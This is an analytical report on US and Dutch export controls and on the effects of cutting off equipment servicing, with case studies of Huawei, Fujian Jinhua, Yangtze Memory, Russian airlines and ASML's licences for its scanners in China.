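Owners of the Huawei P30 Pro noticed little change. The phone received security patches and, in late 2019, Android 10, which added new features. Huawei could build the new version from public source code, but it is unclear how Google could supply its own apps for it under a licence that did not allow new functions. The export restriction applies to Huawei, not to its customers, and Google can send app updates directly to the phone, which is probably why owners could still use Google's app store after the licence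 expired.

The Mate 30 Pro sold in Europe had newer hardware but no Google apps. Some people installed the apps from unofficial websites, but Google warned in February 2020 that these copies might be unreliable or unsafe. Huawei's own app store lacked many popular Western apps. For buyers outside China, the phone was therefore much less useful than the older one, despite its better specifications.

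In May 2020, Huawei took advantage of the cut-off date by selling a "New Edition" of the P30 Pro in Europe, with new colours and Google's apps. It could still include the apps because the underlying model predated the listing.

### Sales and HarmonyOS

Huawei's revenue grew at first after the listing, by 19 percent in 2019, to 859 billion yuan, and by almost 4 percent in 2020. Chinese customers bought more of its phones, partly out of patriotism, and in the second quarter of 2020 it sold more phones than any other company. Huawei estimated that the restrictions had still cost its consumer business at least $10 billion in 2019, mostly outside China. The estimate depends on what the company had expected to sell, so nobody can check it directly.

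Huawei's revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, to 637 billion yuan, and its sales of phones and other consumer products halved. The main cause was the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which the United States had extended to Huawei's chips in May 2020 and tightened on the day it ended the temporary licence. Huawei had also sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020 because it could not get enough components for it, so Honor's sales no longer counted towards Huawei's total. The loss of Google's services cannot explain the fall, which came two years after the listing and also hit sales in China, where Google's app store had never been a selling point.

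Under the tighter rule, BIS said it would still review case by case whether to allow foreign-made chips for products below the 5G level, and Qualcomm later received a licence to sell Huawei 4G chips. Huawei could therefore keep making phones, but they were less attractive than its competitors' 5G models. The United States revoked Qualcomm's licence in 2024.

Huawei had been working on its own operating system before the listing. It announced HarmonyOS in August 2019 and put it on phones in June 2021. Early versions could run Android apps, so Chinese developers did not have to rewrite them. In October 2024, Huawei released a version that could not run them, completing its break with Android in China. By then, HarmonyOS had overtaken Apple's iOS in share of Chinese phone sales.

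Google's services were much easier to replace in China than abroad. Chinese phone owners already used local apps for maps, payments and messages, and Huawei had enough customers there to persuade developers to support it. In Europe, it had to compete with Google's apps and had fewer users to offer developers. In the earlier formula, s was low in China and high elsewhere. By 2024, Huawei's total revenue had recovered to about its 2019 level, but its phone business depended much more on China.

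### Was Huawei offered a deal?

Trump sometimes spoke as if Huawei could get the same treatment as ZTE. In May 2019, he called the company dangerous but said that a trade deal might include it. After meeting Xi in Osaka that June, he said American companies could sell to Huawei again, and BIS later approved some licences. But the trade deal that the United States and China signed in January 2020 left Huawei on the Entity List.

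Other American officials saw Huawei as a threat because China's government could force it to help with spying, which a fine and a new board would not change. Huawei denied that it would spy for anyone, and in September 2019 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, offered to license its 5G technology to a Western company so that customers would have an alternative. The US government did not take up the idea, and it never published conditions for removing Huawei from the list.

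The legal procedures also differed. BIS could end ZTE's ban by settling with the company. Taking Huawei off the Entity List would require a unanimous vote by a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury. Even if Huawei had satisfied the Commerce Department, any other department on the committee could have kept it on the list. The committee can add a company by majority vote.

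Huawei therefore had little reason to believe that concessions would bring relief. The temporary licence is further evidence of this, because its stated purpose was to help customers move away from Huawei. If the US government had expected to restore normal trade after a settlement, it would have had less reason to encourage American carriers to replace Huawei's equipment permanently.

ZTE's ban is suspended, and BIS can reimpose it until 2028 if the company violates the settlement. This gives the United States leverage over ZTE, which still has access to American supplies. The same threat would have much less effect on Huawei, which already has to do without most of them.

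## What happened when servicing stopped

Most owners of Huawei's older phones could keep using them after American updates stopped, but chip factories and airliners depend more heavily on manufacturers' support. In 2018, a Chinese memory-chip factory lost its foreign engineers while it was still installing equipment. A larger factory that was already running lost American support in 2022. Russian airlines have flown Airbus and Boeing aircraft without the manufacturers' support since 2022.

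### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned company, set out in 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. It built a $6 billion factory in Jinjiang and developed its manufacturing process with UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker. Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) describes a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month. The factory was within months of its deadline for starting full production, with a target of about 60,000 wafers a month.

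Micron, an American memory maker, had accused Jinhua and UMC of stealing its trade secrets. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. Its *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) required a licence for everything subject to US export rules, with a presumption of denial. The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) gave a partly economic reason, that Jinhua's new output probably relied on American technology and threatened the long-term viability of American companies that supplied the military. This was a policy of denial, since Jinhua could hardly have met the objection without giving up its plan to make DRAM.

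Engineers from Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, left the day the United States announced the ban. Lam Research, which makes etching machines, and KLA-Tencor (now KLA), which makes inspection equipment, also recalled their staff. Although ASML is Dutch, its engineers left within days and abandoned work on a second production line. Many of Jinhua's employees learned of the departures only afterwards. UMC suspended its joint research on 31 October.

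Jinhua's expansion stopped at once, although the Chinese toolmaker Naura kept delivering machines and Jinhua looked for others in Japan and South Korea. Three months later, the Financial Times reported that Jinhua was struggling to import the parts and tools it needed, according to the hardware news site TechPowerUp. Jinhua never reached its planned output. Huawei engineers later helped restart the factory and refit it for logic chips, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*. The research firm TrendForce describes Jinhua making small batches of low-grade DRAM for consumer electronics with Huawei's support.

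On 27 February 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco found Jinhua not guilty of stealing Micron's secrets (Reuters, *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations that it stole trade secrets*, 2024). Prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to Bloomberg. UMC had pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Micron told Tom's Hardware that it had already settled its own litigation with Jinhua (*Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*). The acquittal did not take Jinhua off the Entity List, and it came more than five years too late to save the original project.

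The growth of CXMT, a rival based in Hefei, gives some idea of what Jinhua lost. CXMT also began in 2016 with plans to make DRAM, but it kept its American suppliers in 2018. That November, Samsung Securities analysts wrote that most market watchers expected both companies to fail. CXMT is now China's leading DRAM maker and raised 66.6 billion yuan in a 2026 share sale, according to Caixin's *Chinese Memory Chipmaker YMTC Parent Files for $4.9 Billion IPO* (2026).

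The comparison does not isolate the effect of servicing, because Jinhua lost its engineers, new machines, spare parts and research partner within days of one another. For a factory at that stage, a servicing ban also does much the same damage as a sales ban, because the maker's engineers have to assemble a new machine, align it and show that it works before it can produce anything. They then help adjust it to work with the machines before and after it in the process.

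### The rule on American support

The 2018 restriction applied to one company. In October 2022, BIS restricted support for every factory in China that made chips above certain technical thresholds. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, a briefing by the official then in charge of export administration at BIS, lists them:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon
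- DRAM with a half-pitch, a measure of line spacing, of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers of memory cells

From 7 October, suppliers needed a licence to send any American tool or component to such a factory. From 12 October, "US persons" also needed a licence to support the factory's chip production with items that American export rules did not otherwise cover. The term includes US citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

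The rule on components could stop an American company from sending a spare pump, and the rule on people could keep an American engineer from repairing even a Japanese machine with Japanese parts. *Prohibited US Person Activities* (2022), a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the rule on people also covered shipping such items and helping others ship them. The current text in the eCFR excludes clerical work such as arranging a shipment.

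The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the rule on its power to control Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction. That power had generally applied only when people knew what they were contributing to. BIS argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China's military-civil fusion policy made this hard to know, so it required a licence even when an engineer could not tell what the chips were for. Like Jinhua, the factories had no published way to earn relief. Kendler, like Sullivan, said the aim was the largest possible lead.

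### Yangtze Memory

Yangtze Memory, a NAND flash maker based in Wuhan, began mass-producing 128-layer chips in 2021 and 232-layer chips in 2022, so the new rule covered its most advanced production. On 7 October, BIS also put the company on the Unverified List, which restricts purchases of American technology by organisations that officials have been unable to check. BIS moved it to the Entity List that December.

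Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began withdrawing staff within a week. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that it was unclear which of the new restrictions had prompted the withdrawals. Mezha's *American suppliers have suspended work with a major Chinese manufacturer of memory* (2022) cites a Wall Street Journal report that suppliers had suspended support for installed machines and stopped installing new ones. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* adds that KLA and Lam were withdrawing dozens of technicians and pausing upgrades.

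Yangtze Memory also lost some of its own experts. It asked American citizens and permanent residents in core posts to resign, according to Jeong's *US Export Controls Leave No Choice*. A senior engineer said some of them had been responsible for breakthroughs in the company's technology.

The withdrawal affected other factories too. KLA stopped servicing advanced production lines throughout China, and Lam told its American employees not to serve Chinese customers, according to S&P Global. Applied Materials estimated that the rules would cost it about $400 million in sales in one quarter. Yuan reported that Lam laid off some of its staff in China.

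Yangtze Memory's machines did not stop. One person familiar with the company had told Bloomberg that it could probably keep some lines running on stockpiled components. The clearest signs of trouble that winter were layoffs and cancelled orders. Caixin's *Yangtze Memory Kicks Terminated Workers Out of Apartments* (2023) put the layoffs at 5 to 10 percent of a workforce of more than 10,000. The company also cancelled up to 70 percent of its equipment orders with Naura within four months, according to a source quoted in Pan's *China’s top memory chip maker YMTC slashes equipment orders amid US sanctions*.

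Neither the job cuts nor the cancelled orders are good evidence of lost servicing. Memory prices had collapsed, and Micron, which faced no such restrictions, was also cutting about 10 percent of its staff, according to Fortune (2022). The cancelled orders are better evidence of the effect on expansion, because a production line needs a complete set of machines. A company that cannot buy American etching tools has less use for the Chinese tools that would run on the same line.

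TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) warned that Yangtze Memory's attempt to catch up might fail. In an analysis that TechPowerUp reproduced, TrendForce also expected the company to lose opportunities to gain market share.

Instead, Yangtze Memory grew. By September 2025, it could process nearly 130,000 wafers a month, according to EEFocus' *长江存储落子三期项目，扩产欲夺全球 NAND 15%份额，定价权在望* (2025). By August 2026, Caixin put capacity at about 160,000 and reported that the lines were full. A third phase, due to start by the end of the year, would eventually add another 100,000. China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026) cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that the company had 14 percent of world NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, which put it third behind Samsung and SK Hynix.

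YMTC's profits are weaker evidence of recovery. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 47 billion yuan, about three times the average quarter of 2025. But TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026) reports that the company's average NAND price rose 173 percent over the same period. Higher prices alone would have multiplied revenue by 2.7, so the volume sold rose by only about 9 percent.

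The loss of new equipment probably did more lasting harm. Adding layers to a memory chip requires newer machines to deposit the material and etch deep, narrow holes through it. Yangtze Memory was among the first companies to reach 232 layers, in 2022. In September 2025, it was still selling chips of that generation, though an improved version had 294 layers, including those that do not store data. SK Hynix had begun mass-producing a 321-layer chip in late 2024. Caixin reports that Yangtze Memory is now moving toward products with more than 300 layers.

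Losing service would likely cause more breakdowns or more defective chips on machines installed before October 2022. Yangtze Memory does not publish figures for either, and its total capacity doesn't isolate the effect because it includes machines that arrived later. The American withdrawal evidently did not close the factory, but it may have made production less efficient.

It is also unclear who now maintains Yangtze Memory's American machines. The company could have trained its own technicians, hired people who had left the toolmakers, or bought parts through intermediaries. It has also turned to Chinese suppliers. The trade press reported in 2025 that it was planning a trial line using only Chinese tools, which would have been pointless if foreign equipment had remained easy to get. However, the 2022 rules also restricted American parts for Chinese toolmakers, so replacing the machines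 did not end the dependence on American parts.

The evidence from SMIC is similarly mixed. In August 2023, ten months after KLA and Lam pulled back, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. In May 2025, SMIC told investors that a problem during annual maintenance and faults in newly installed equipment had reduced its yield, the share of chips that work. Visits from the equipment makers' engineers might have prevented these problems, but SMIC did not blame export controls, and such problems also occur in factories with full support.

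### Russia's Western airliners

Russian airlines had about 980 passenger jets in service when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to IBA, an aviation consultancy. They leased 515 of them from foreign companies. Within days, the European Union banned the supply of aircraft, parts, repairs, inspections and technical assistance to Russia. The United States imposed licence requirements, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts, maintenance and technical support. In April, BIS issued denial orders against Aeroflot, Utair and Azur Air, which made it risky for workshops anywhere to service their American aircraft.

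Foreign owners demanded their planes back. Russia lost 78 aircraft that were abroad, according to its transport minister, but kept most of the others and put them on its own register. Its airlines still had a large fleet, trained mechanics and some stocks of parts.

They also lost some software support. An airliner's navigation database normally needs an update every 28 days, and airlines rely on manufacturers for revised maintenance instructions. An aircraft can still fly with an expired database, and aviation rules often allow this if the crew checks its contents against current charts.

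| Year | Passengers on Russian airlines | State of the fleet and its supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 111 million | Normal foreign support |
| 2022 | 95 million | Airlines begin stripping grounded aircraft for parts |
| 2023 | 105 million | Parts arrive through third countries; Aeroflot sends an Airbus to Iran for repair |
| 2024 | 112 million | Airlines ground about half of their newest narrow-body Airbus jets |
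| 2025 | About 109 million | Regulator forecasts the retirement of 109 foreign aircraft by 2030 |

Passenger numbers, which come from Russia's aviation regulator, fell in 2022 and recovered within two years. The fall had causes besides maintenance, since many countries closed their airspace to Russian airlines and Russia shut airports near Ukraine. In 2025, drone attacks repeatedly interrupted flights. Passenger numbers can also hold steady while the fleet shrinks, because airlines can fill more seats or fly each aircraft more often.

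Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot was taking parts from a nearly new Airbus A350 and several other jets. Flight-tracking data showed that about 50 Aeroflot aircraft, 15 percent of its fleet, had not flown since late July, including some stranded abroad. The Russian government had already advised airlines to use some aircraft for parts so that the rest could fly until at least 2025.

Smuggling made this less urgent. Reuters calculated from customs records that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. Intermediaries in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, China, Kyrgyzstan and other countries bought and resold them. A part for a common Boeing or Airbus can come from hundreds of airlines, dealers and repair shops, so its maker cannot easily trace how it was diverted.

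Russian airlines found newer aircraft harder to maintain. In October 2024, the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that 34 of the country's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were idle. Few workshops can overhaul their engines. Some of the engines also had a manufacturing defect that grounded aircraft in other countries, so the sanctions do not explain every idle jet. Still, these jets are a better comparison for an advanced chipmaking scanner than the rest of the fleet is, because the specialised repairs they need are harder to obtain secretly.

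The safety record is difficult to interpret. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an independent Russian newspaper in exile, counted 208 technical incidents on Russian passenger aircraft in 2024, up from 161 in 2023. The count relies on public reports, and journalists had more reason to look for incidents after the sanctions. In September 2023, a Ural Airlines A320 landed in a Siberian wheat field after a hydraulic failure, and no one was seriously injured. No Boeing or Airbus flown by a Russian airline had a fatal crash in the first three years of the ban. Fatal crashes are so rare that there might have been none even if the risk was much higher.

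Russia has had little success replacing the fleet. Its 2022 plan called for about 1,000 domestically made airliners by 2030, but its factories had delivered about a dozen by 2025. Russian airlines have mostly kept flying Western aircraft by finding other sources of support for them.

The sanctions did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but access to servicing remained valuable enough to bargain over. In September 2025, Russia asked the UN's aviation agency to support easing the restrictions on parts. That month, the United States agreed to let Belavia, the state airline of Belarus, service and buy parts for its Boeing aircraft, and Belarus released 52 prisoners. Belavia had been under similar American restrictions since 2022. The exchange resembles ZTE's settlement more than the restrictions on Yangtze Memory, because Belarus could get relief in return for something specific.

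### What carries over to lithography

The effect of losing service depended heavily on how much the customer already knew. Jinhua still needed outside engineers to build its production lines. Yangtze Memory had run production lines for several years, and its staff had seen many of the common faults. Airlines were even better prepared, because they do much of their own maintenance from detailed manuals and train mechanics to work without the manufacturer present. Chip toolmakers share less of that knowledge with their customers than aircraft makers do.

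The number of identical machines also matters. Suppose each machine has k kinds of critical part, one of each, and r is the annual rate at which each part fails beyond repair. If no replacements are available, the share of machines still running after t years is:

without sharing parts = e^(−k × r × t)

with sharing across a large fleet ≈ e^(−r × t)

Sharing helps because a machine with one broken part can supply its working parts to the others. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each machine has ten critical parts, each failing at a rate of 5 percent a year. Without sharing, 22 percent of the machines would still run after three years, compared with 86 percent in a large fleet that shared parts. The calculation assumes that parts are interchangeable and that nobody can buy more. The owner of a single machine gets no benefit from sharing, so even a few spare parts from outside could make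 a great difference.

Cannibalising machines for parts should work less well for DUV scanners than for airliners. Russian airlines had hundreds of similar Boeing and Airbus jets, and thousands more were flying elsewhere. Chinese companies own many scanners, but of several models, and competing factories may not want to give up machines to keep a rival's running. A transplanted part may also need recalibration with the maker's software. Cannibalisation should work better for a common older model than for a rare new one.

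Scanners also tolerate less imprecision than airliners. An airliner has backup systems and can legally fly with certain equipment out of order, whereas a scanner that moves a wafer a few nanometres off target can ruin the chips on it, even if every motor still runs. Yangtze Memory's experience may understate this problem. NAND makers add storage capacity largely by stacking more layers, so they depend more on deposition and etching, and less on the finest lithography, than makers of advanced processors do.

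Safety rules complicate the comparison between airlines and chip factories. Aviation authorities require airlines to discard some engine parts after a set number of flights, even if the parts look sound. A government can relax these limits to keep aircraft flying, but the added danger may not show for years. A chip factory can try an improvised repair with much less risk to life, and tests on the next wafers will soon show whether it worked.

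No public record describes an advanced factory that kept running for years after losing all outside support for its lithography machines. Jinhua lost ASML's engineers before it reached volume production, and the documented losses of support at Yangtze Memory mostly involved American makers of other tools. Anyone forecasting how long ASML's machines would run without support, including both sides of the MATCH Act debate, has to extrapolate from these cases.

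## Dutch licences for ASML's parts, software and servicing

Since September 2023, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to send parts, software or technical information for its best immersion DUV scanners outside the European Union. The requirement applies even to machines bought years earlier. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would let some of these licences lapse for Chinese factories, and some later accounts described this as a ban. The Dutch government never announced a ban, and ASML was still servicing scanners in China in late 2026.

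### The 2023 regulation

The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), a rule published in the Dutch official gazette, the Staatscourant, has seven short articles. Article 2 forbids exporting listed chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the trade minister. The minister can attach conditions to a licence or limit what it covers. The minister can also revoke it if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions, or if foreign and security policy requires it, even when the exporter has done nothing wrong.

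The regulation does not name China. An annex defines the equipment by its performance, starting with resolution. It covers scanners that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, as calculated by the formula given earlier with k₁ at its physical limit. With 193-nanometre light, that takes a numerical aperture of at least 1.07. A lens working in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so the threshold separates immersion scanners from older "dry" ones.

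The second test is overlay, which measures how accurately a scanner places a new pattern on top of one it printed earlier. The 2023 annex covered immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better, so it applied to the NXT:2000i and later models.

The annex also lists specially designed parts, software for using the machines, and the technology necessary to use them. EU export rules define "use" to include maintenance and repair, so the regulation also covers servicing. However, the EU's general notes exempt the minimum technical information needed to repair goods whose export a government has authorised, so ASML may not need a separate licence for every repair instruction.

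An exporter can apply for an individual licence, for one type of item and one destination, or a global licence, which can cover several of each. The Dutch customs service's application form, *Aanvraag Vergunning uitvoer geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, also covers technology sent by email or over the internet. Under EU rules, both kinds normally last up to two years.

The government expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that. ASML could hardly supply its customers' spare parts with 20 licences a year if each covered one shipment, so officials probably expected each licence to cover many. Refusing to renew a few of them could therefore stop a lot of servicing.

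### How the list grew

| In force from | Main change for lithography |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Immersion scanners with overlay of 1.50 nm or better |
| 7 September 2024 | Immersion scanners with overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm |
| 1 April 2025 | Equipment that raises a listed scanner's output by at least 1 percent; software that optimises DUV mask patterns; some measuring and inspection machines |
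| 15 November 2025 | The 2023 group of immersion scanners moves to the EU's common list; the 2024 group and the output upgrades stay on the Dutch list |

The 2024 amendment extended the Dutch licence requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and their software and technology. The United States had restricted these models since October 2023 because they contained some American parts. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports that ASML struggled with the separate American and Dutch requirements, and that Dutch members of parliament asked what the American rule meant for national sovereignty. ASML then applied to the Dutch government for export licences for both models, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

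Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) kept existing licences valid until their stated end dates. BIS gave American suppliers far less time in October 2022, when its restrictions on supporting advanced Chinese factories took effect within days.

The third version, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), addressed upgrades, using a threshold of a 1 percent gain in speed. On a scanner that prints 275 wafers an hour, that is fewer than three wafers, so the rule covers almost any hardware meant to make a listed machine faster. American officials must make a similar judgment about whether a new tool for Samsung's Chinese factory counts as maintenance or expansion. The Dutch rule at least has a numerical threshold, although a replacement part that works slightly better than the old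 one could still cause a dispute.

The November 2025 change mattered less to ASML, which already needed licences for these machines. Dutch customs converted its existing licences automatically, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). However, the EU list binds every member state, so it also covers a listed item that a supplier ships directly from Germany to China, but this coverage is not automatic for the older scanners.

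### What engineers do to a scanner

ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, including service engineers, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for 2025. Much of their work is planned maintenance. They clean the table that holds the wafer, where a single particle can push part of the pattern out of focus. They also replace filters and seals, and check the system that keeps a thin layer of pure water under the lens.

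The laser wears out faster than most other parts of the machine. It makes ultraviolet light by passing electric discharges through a gas thousands of times a second, which erodes its electrodes and dirties its windows. Technicians refresh the gas regularly and replace the discharge chamber, typically after tens of billions of pulses. The optics that carry the light also degrade, but more slowly.

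After replacing a part, engineers often have to print test patterns, measure how far each one is from its intended position, and adjust the scanner's settings. They also do this between repairs because the machine drifts. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, writes in the report that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter in work this precise.

When a fault is hard to find, local engineers send the machine's records to specialists elsewhere, who suggest tests or a repair. ASML also releases software updates that fix faults and improve the corrections a scanner makes as it prints.

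Even ASML has found some of its oldest machines hard to support as knowledge about them is lost. It introduced the PAS 5500 in the early 1990s and plans to keep it working until at least 2035. Suppliers have stopped making some of the electronics and experienced engineers have retired, so ASML has had to recover documents and reverse-engineer parts of its own product. A Chinese company trying the same with an immersion scanner would start with less information than ASML did. But nearly all PAS 5500s are still in use, which suggests that determined engineers can keep an older machine running for a very long time.

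### What crosses the border

| Task | What may need a Dutch or EU licence | What local engineers can do without a new export |
|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | Specially designed replacement parts | Clean, inspect and fit parts from local stock |
| Laser and optics | Specially designed modules sent from the EU | Refresh gas and fit modules already in China |
| Calibration | New calibration software or technical data | Run the routines already on the machine |
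| Remote diagnosis | Controlled technical advice sent to China | Read fault records and follow existing manuals |
| Software releases | The new software, on a disk or by download | Keep using the installed version |
| Output upgrades | The upgrade equipment and its software | Little beyond adjusting existing settings |

Sending a scanner's fault records from China to the Netherlands is not a Dutch export, but sending a detailed repair procedure back to China can be. Standard screws and cables do not need a licence under this regulation because they are not specially designed for a listed machine.

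A local engineer who takes a part from a warehouse in China and fits it there does not export anything from the Netherlands. The part's original export licence may still limit where it can go, since applicants promise to deliver goods only to the recipient or end user they named. The engineer may therefore be unable to use one customer's licensed part at another customer's factory, even if the same warehouse serves both.

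Parts may cross a border twice for repair, since a customer may send a broken module abroad and receive a repaired one. In 2025, ASML reused 90 percent of the parts returned from customers and its own factories. In its previous annual report, it announced a repair and reuse centre in Beijing, which could shorten these journeys. But a local centre would still depend on exports of components, instructions and test software.

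American law applies separately, so a Dutch licence does not authorise Cymer, the San Diego subsidiary that makes many of ASML's lasers, to ship a laser chamber from California. The annual report says that American measures, including limits on support by US persons, have restricted ASML's ability to supply some products and services. Some Chinese factories may therefore have received less servicing even though the Dutch government did not refuse a licence.

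If the Netherlands stopped issuing licences, trained staff could continue cleaning and routine adjustments for years, but a broken module with no spare in China could stop a scanner the same day.

### The 2024 report and what followed

In March 2024, Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, said the United States was pressing allies to stop their companies from servicing key components of Chinese customers' machines. It was less concerned about parts that the Chinese could repair themselves. He travelled to the Netherlands in April to discuss this with the government and ASML.

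On 29 August, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Dutch government had decided not to renew ASML's licences to maintain its best DUV machines in China and supply their spare parts when those licences expired at the end of the year. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (Van Gerven, 2024) summarised the report for the Dutch technology magazine *Bits&Chips*. On 30 August, Prime Minister Dick Schoof said his government would take ASML's economic interests into account.

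The amendment of 6 September widened the list of machines but did not prohibit servicing. Four days later, the foreign ministry clarified that ASML needed licences to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it had already sold, as Sterling reported for Reuters. The clarification did not confirm Bloomberg's story that the government would refuse those licences.

Dutch members of parliament then asked the trade minister, Reinette Klever, whether the government wanted to restrict ASML's exports to China. Klever (2024) answered no and said that the measure controlled exports without limiting them. In another set of answers the same day, the Dutch government said it controlled servicing by controlling exports of specially designed parts, software and technology.

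Klever's distinction was too simple, because a licence requirement limits exports whenever the minister refuses a licence. The Japan Times (2024) reported that her predecessor, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, had defended recent denials to ASML by pointing to the possible military use of its equipment. Around the end of 2023, the government had also partly revoked a licence to ship new NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners, which affected a small number of customers in China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The revocation did not concern servicing.

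There is no comparable public confirmation of a refused servicing licence. In November 2025, ASML told the Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025) that it exported only machines and parts that had a valid licence or did not need one. That is consistent with the government having renewed the licences, but ASML did not say how many it held or which factories they covered.

Events in 2026 are better evidence that a general ban never happened. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch government opposed an American bill that would bar ASML from servicing machines it had already sold in China. If the Netherlands had ended this servicing two years earlier, it would have had much less to defend. Bloomberg's sources may have described a real plan that the government later dropped or softened. The government may also have refused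 parts for particular factories without saying so.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the Dutch government applies these licences. Reuters reported in January 2025 that the government left most of ASML's sales to China out of its published figures on dual-use exports. Even complete sales figures would not show whether officials had shortened a servicing licence or excluded a factory from it. To show that, the government would have to publish the number of applications, refusals and expiries, perhaps grouped by machine type to protect customers' identities.

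### What Chinese servicing is worth

Servicing is almost as profitable for ASML as selling new machines. In 2025 the company kept 51 percent of its €8.2 billion service and upgrade income as gross profit, compared with 53 percent of its income from new machines.

China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's total sales in 2025, down from 36.1 percent the year before, and Quell reports that ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026. ASML does not report its service income from China separately. If China's share of service income matched its share of total sales, it would have come to about €2.4 billion in 2025. The true figure is probably lower, because some of ASML's service income comes from EUV scanners, which it has never shipped to China.

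A conflicting press figure allows a better estimate. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) puts China's share of 2025 revenue at 33 percent. That is too high for total sales but would make sense as a share of new machines, which is how ASML's quarterly results break down sales by region. On that reading:

- total sales to China: 0.291 × €32.7 billion = €9.5 billion
- new machines: 0.33 × €24.5 billion = €8.1 billion
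- service and upgrades: €9.5 billion − €8.1 billion = €1.4 billion

This would be about 17 percent of ASML's service income and 4 percent of its total sales. The subtraction magnifies rounding errors, so the estimate could be more than €100 million too high or too low.

Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) credits Bank of America with an estimate that a ban on both sales and servicing could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. IO+ attributes the same percentages to Dassen, but as a warning about a full ban on servicing alone. That is far less plausible, because the loss would be at least €4.6 billion on 2025 sales, more than half of what ASML earns from servicing worldwide.

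### Why the Dutch decide case by case

The government mainly argues that it needs to know who will use a machine and for what. The 2023 regulation calls the licence requirement proportionate because advanced chips can help a country build modern weapons, but most of the equipment's uses are civilian. Officials decide on each application individually, so they can approve parts for a foreign-owned memory factory in China, for example, and refuse them to a supplier of the Chinese armed forces. According to IO+, the Dutch also think export controls work best when allies cooperate voluntarily.

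In a March 2023 letter to parliament, the Dutch government said that, besides protecting security, it wanted to avoid long-term strategic dependence on other countries and preserve Dutch technological leadership. These aims fit a policy of denial better than one of coercion, because China could not satisfy them by changing its conduct. The power to revoke licences for foreign policy reasons could support coercion, but the government has never published terms that Beijing or a Chinese factory could meet to keep the factory's equipment serviced.

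American critics think selective controls allow too many sales. In October 2025, the US House select committee on China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. It blamed differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules for some of the sales and called for restrictions on China as a whole instead of on particular companies.

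The paperwork supports some of this criticism. Douane asks for an end-use statement certified by the authorities in the buyer's country or a body they authorise. When the buyer is a Chinese factory, the Dutch are relying on the government whose military plans worry them. A factory can also be making phone chips when it applies for a part and accept a military order a year later.

A Dutch investigation by Nieuwsuur, reported by Techzine, found that in 2024 ASML sold an essential component for chipmaking machines to a military research institute belonging to CETC, a Chinese state electronics group. The government replied that not every component needed a licence. Case-by-case review cannot prevent the sale of a part that doesn't need one. The government could add more parts to the list of controlled goods, or require a licence for anything going to a known military customer, without banning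 servicing throughout China.

In June 2026, Klever's successor, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, called the Dutch checks "ontzettend robuust" (extremely robust), according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026). The CETC sale makes that claim hard to accept for components. But the critics' objections are stronger against new sales than against servicing. The Dutch government cannot take back a scanner once it is in China, but when a servicing licence expires, officials can ask again what the factory has been making.

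## The MATCH Act and the dispute over a servicing ban

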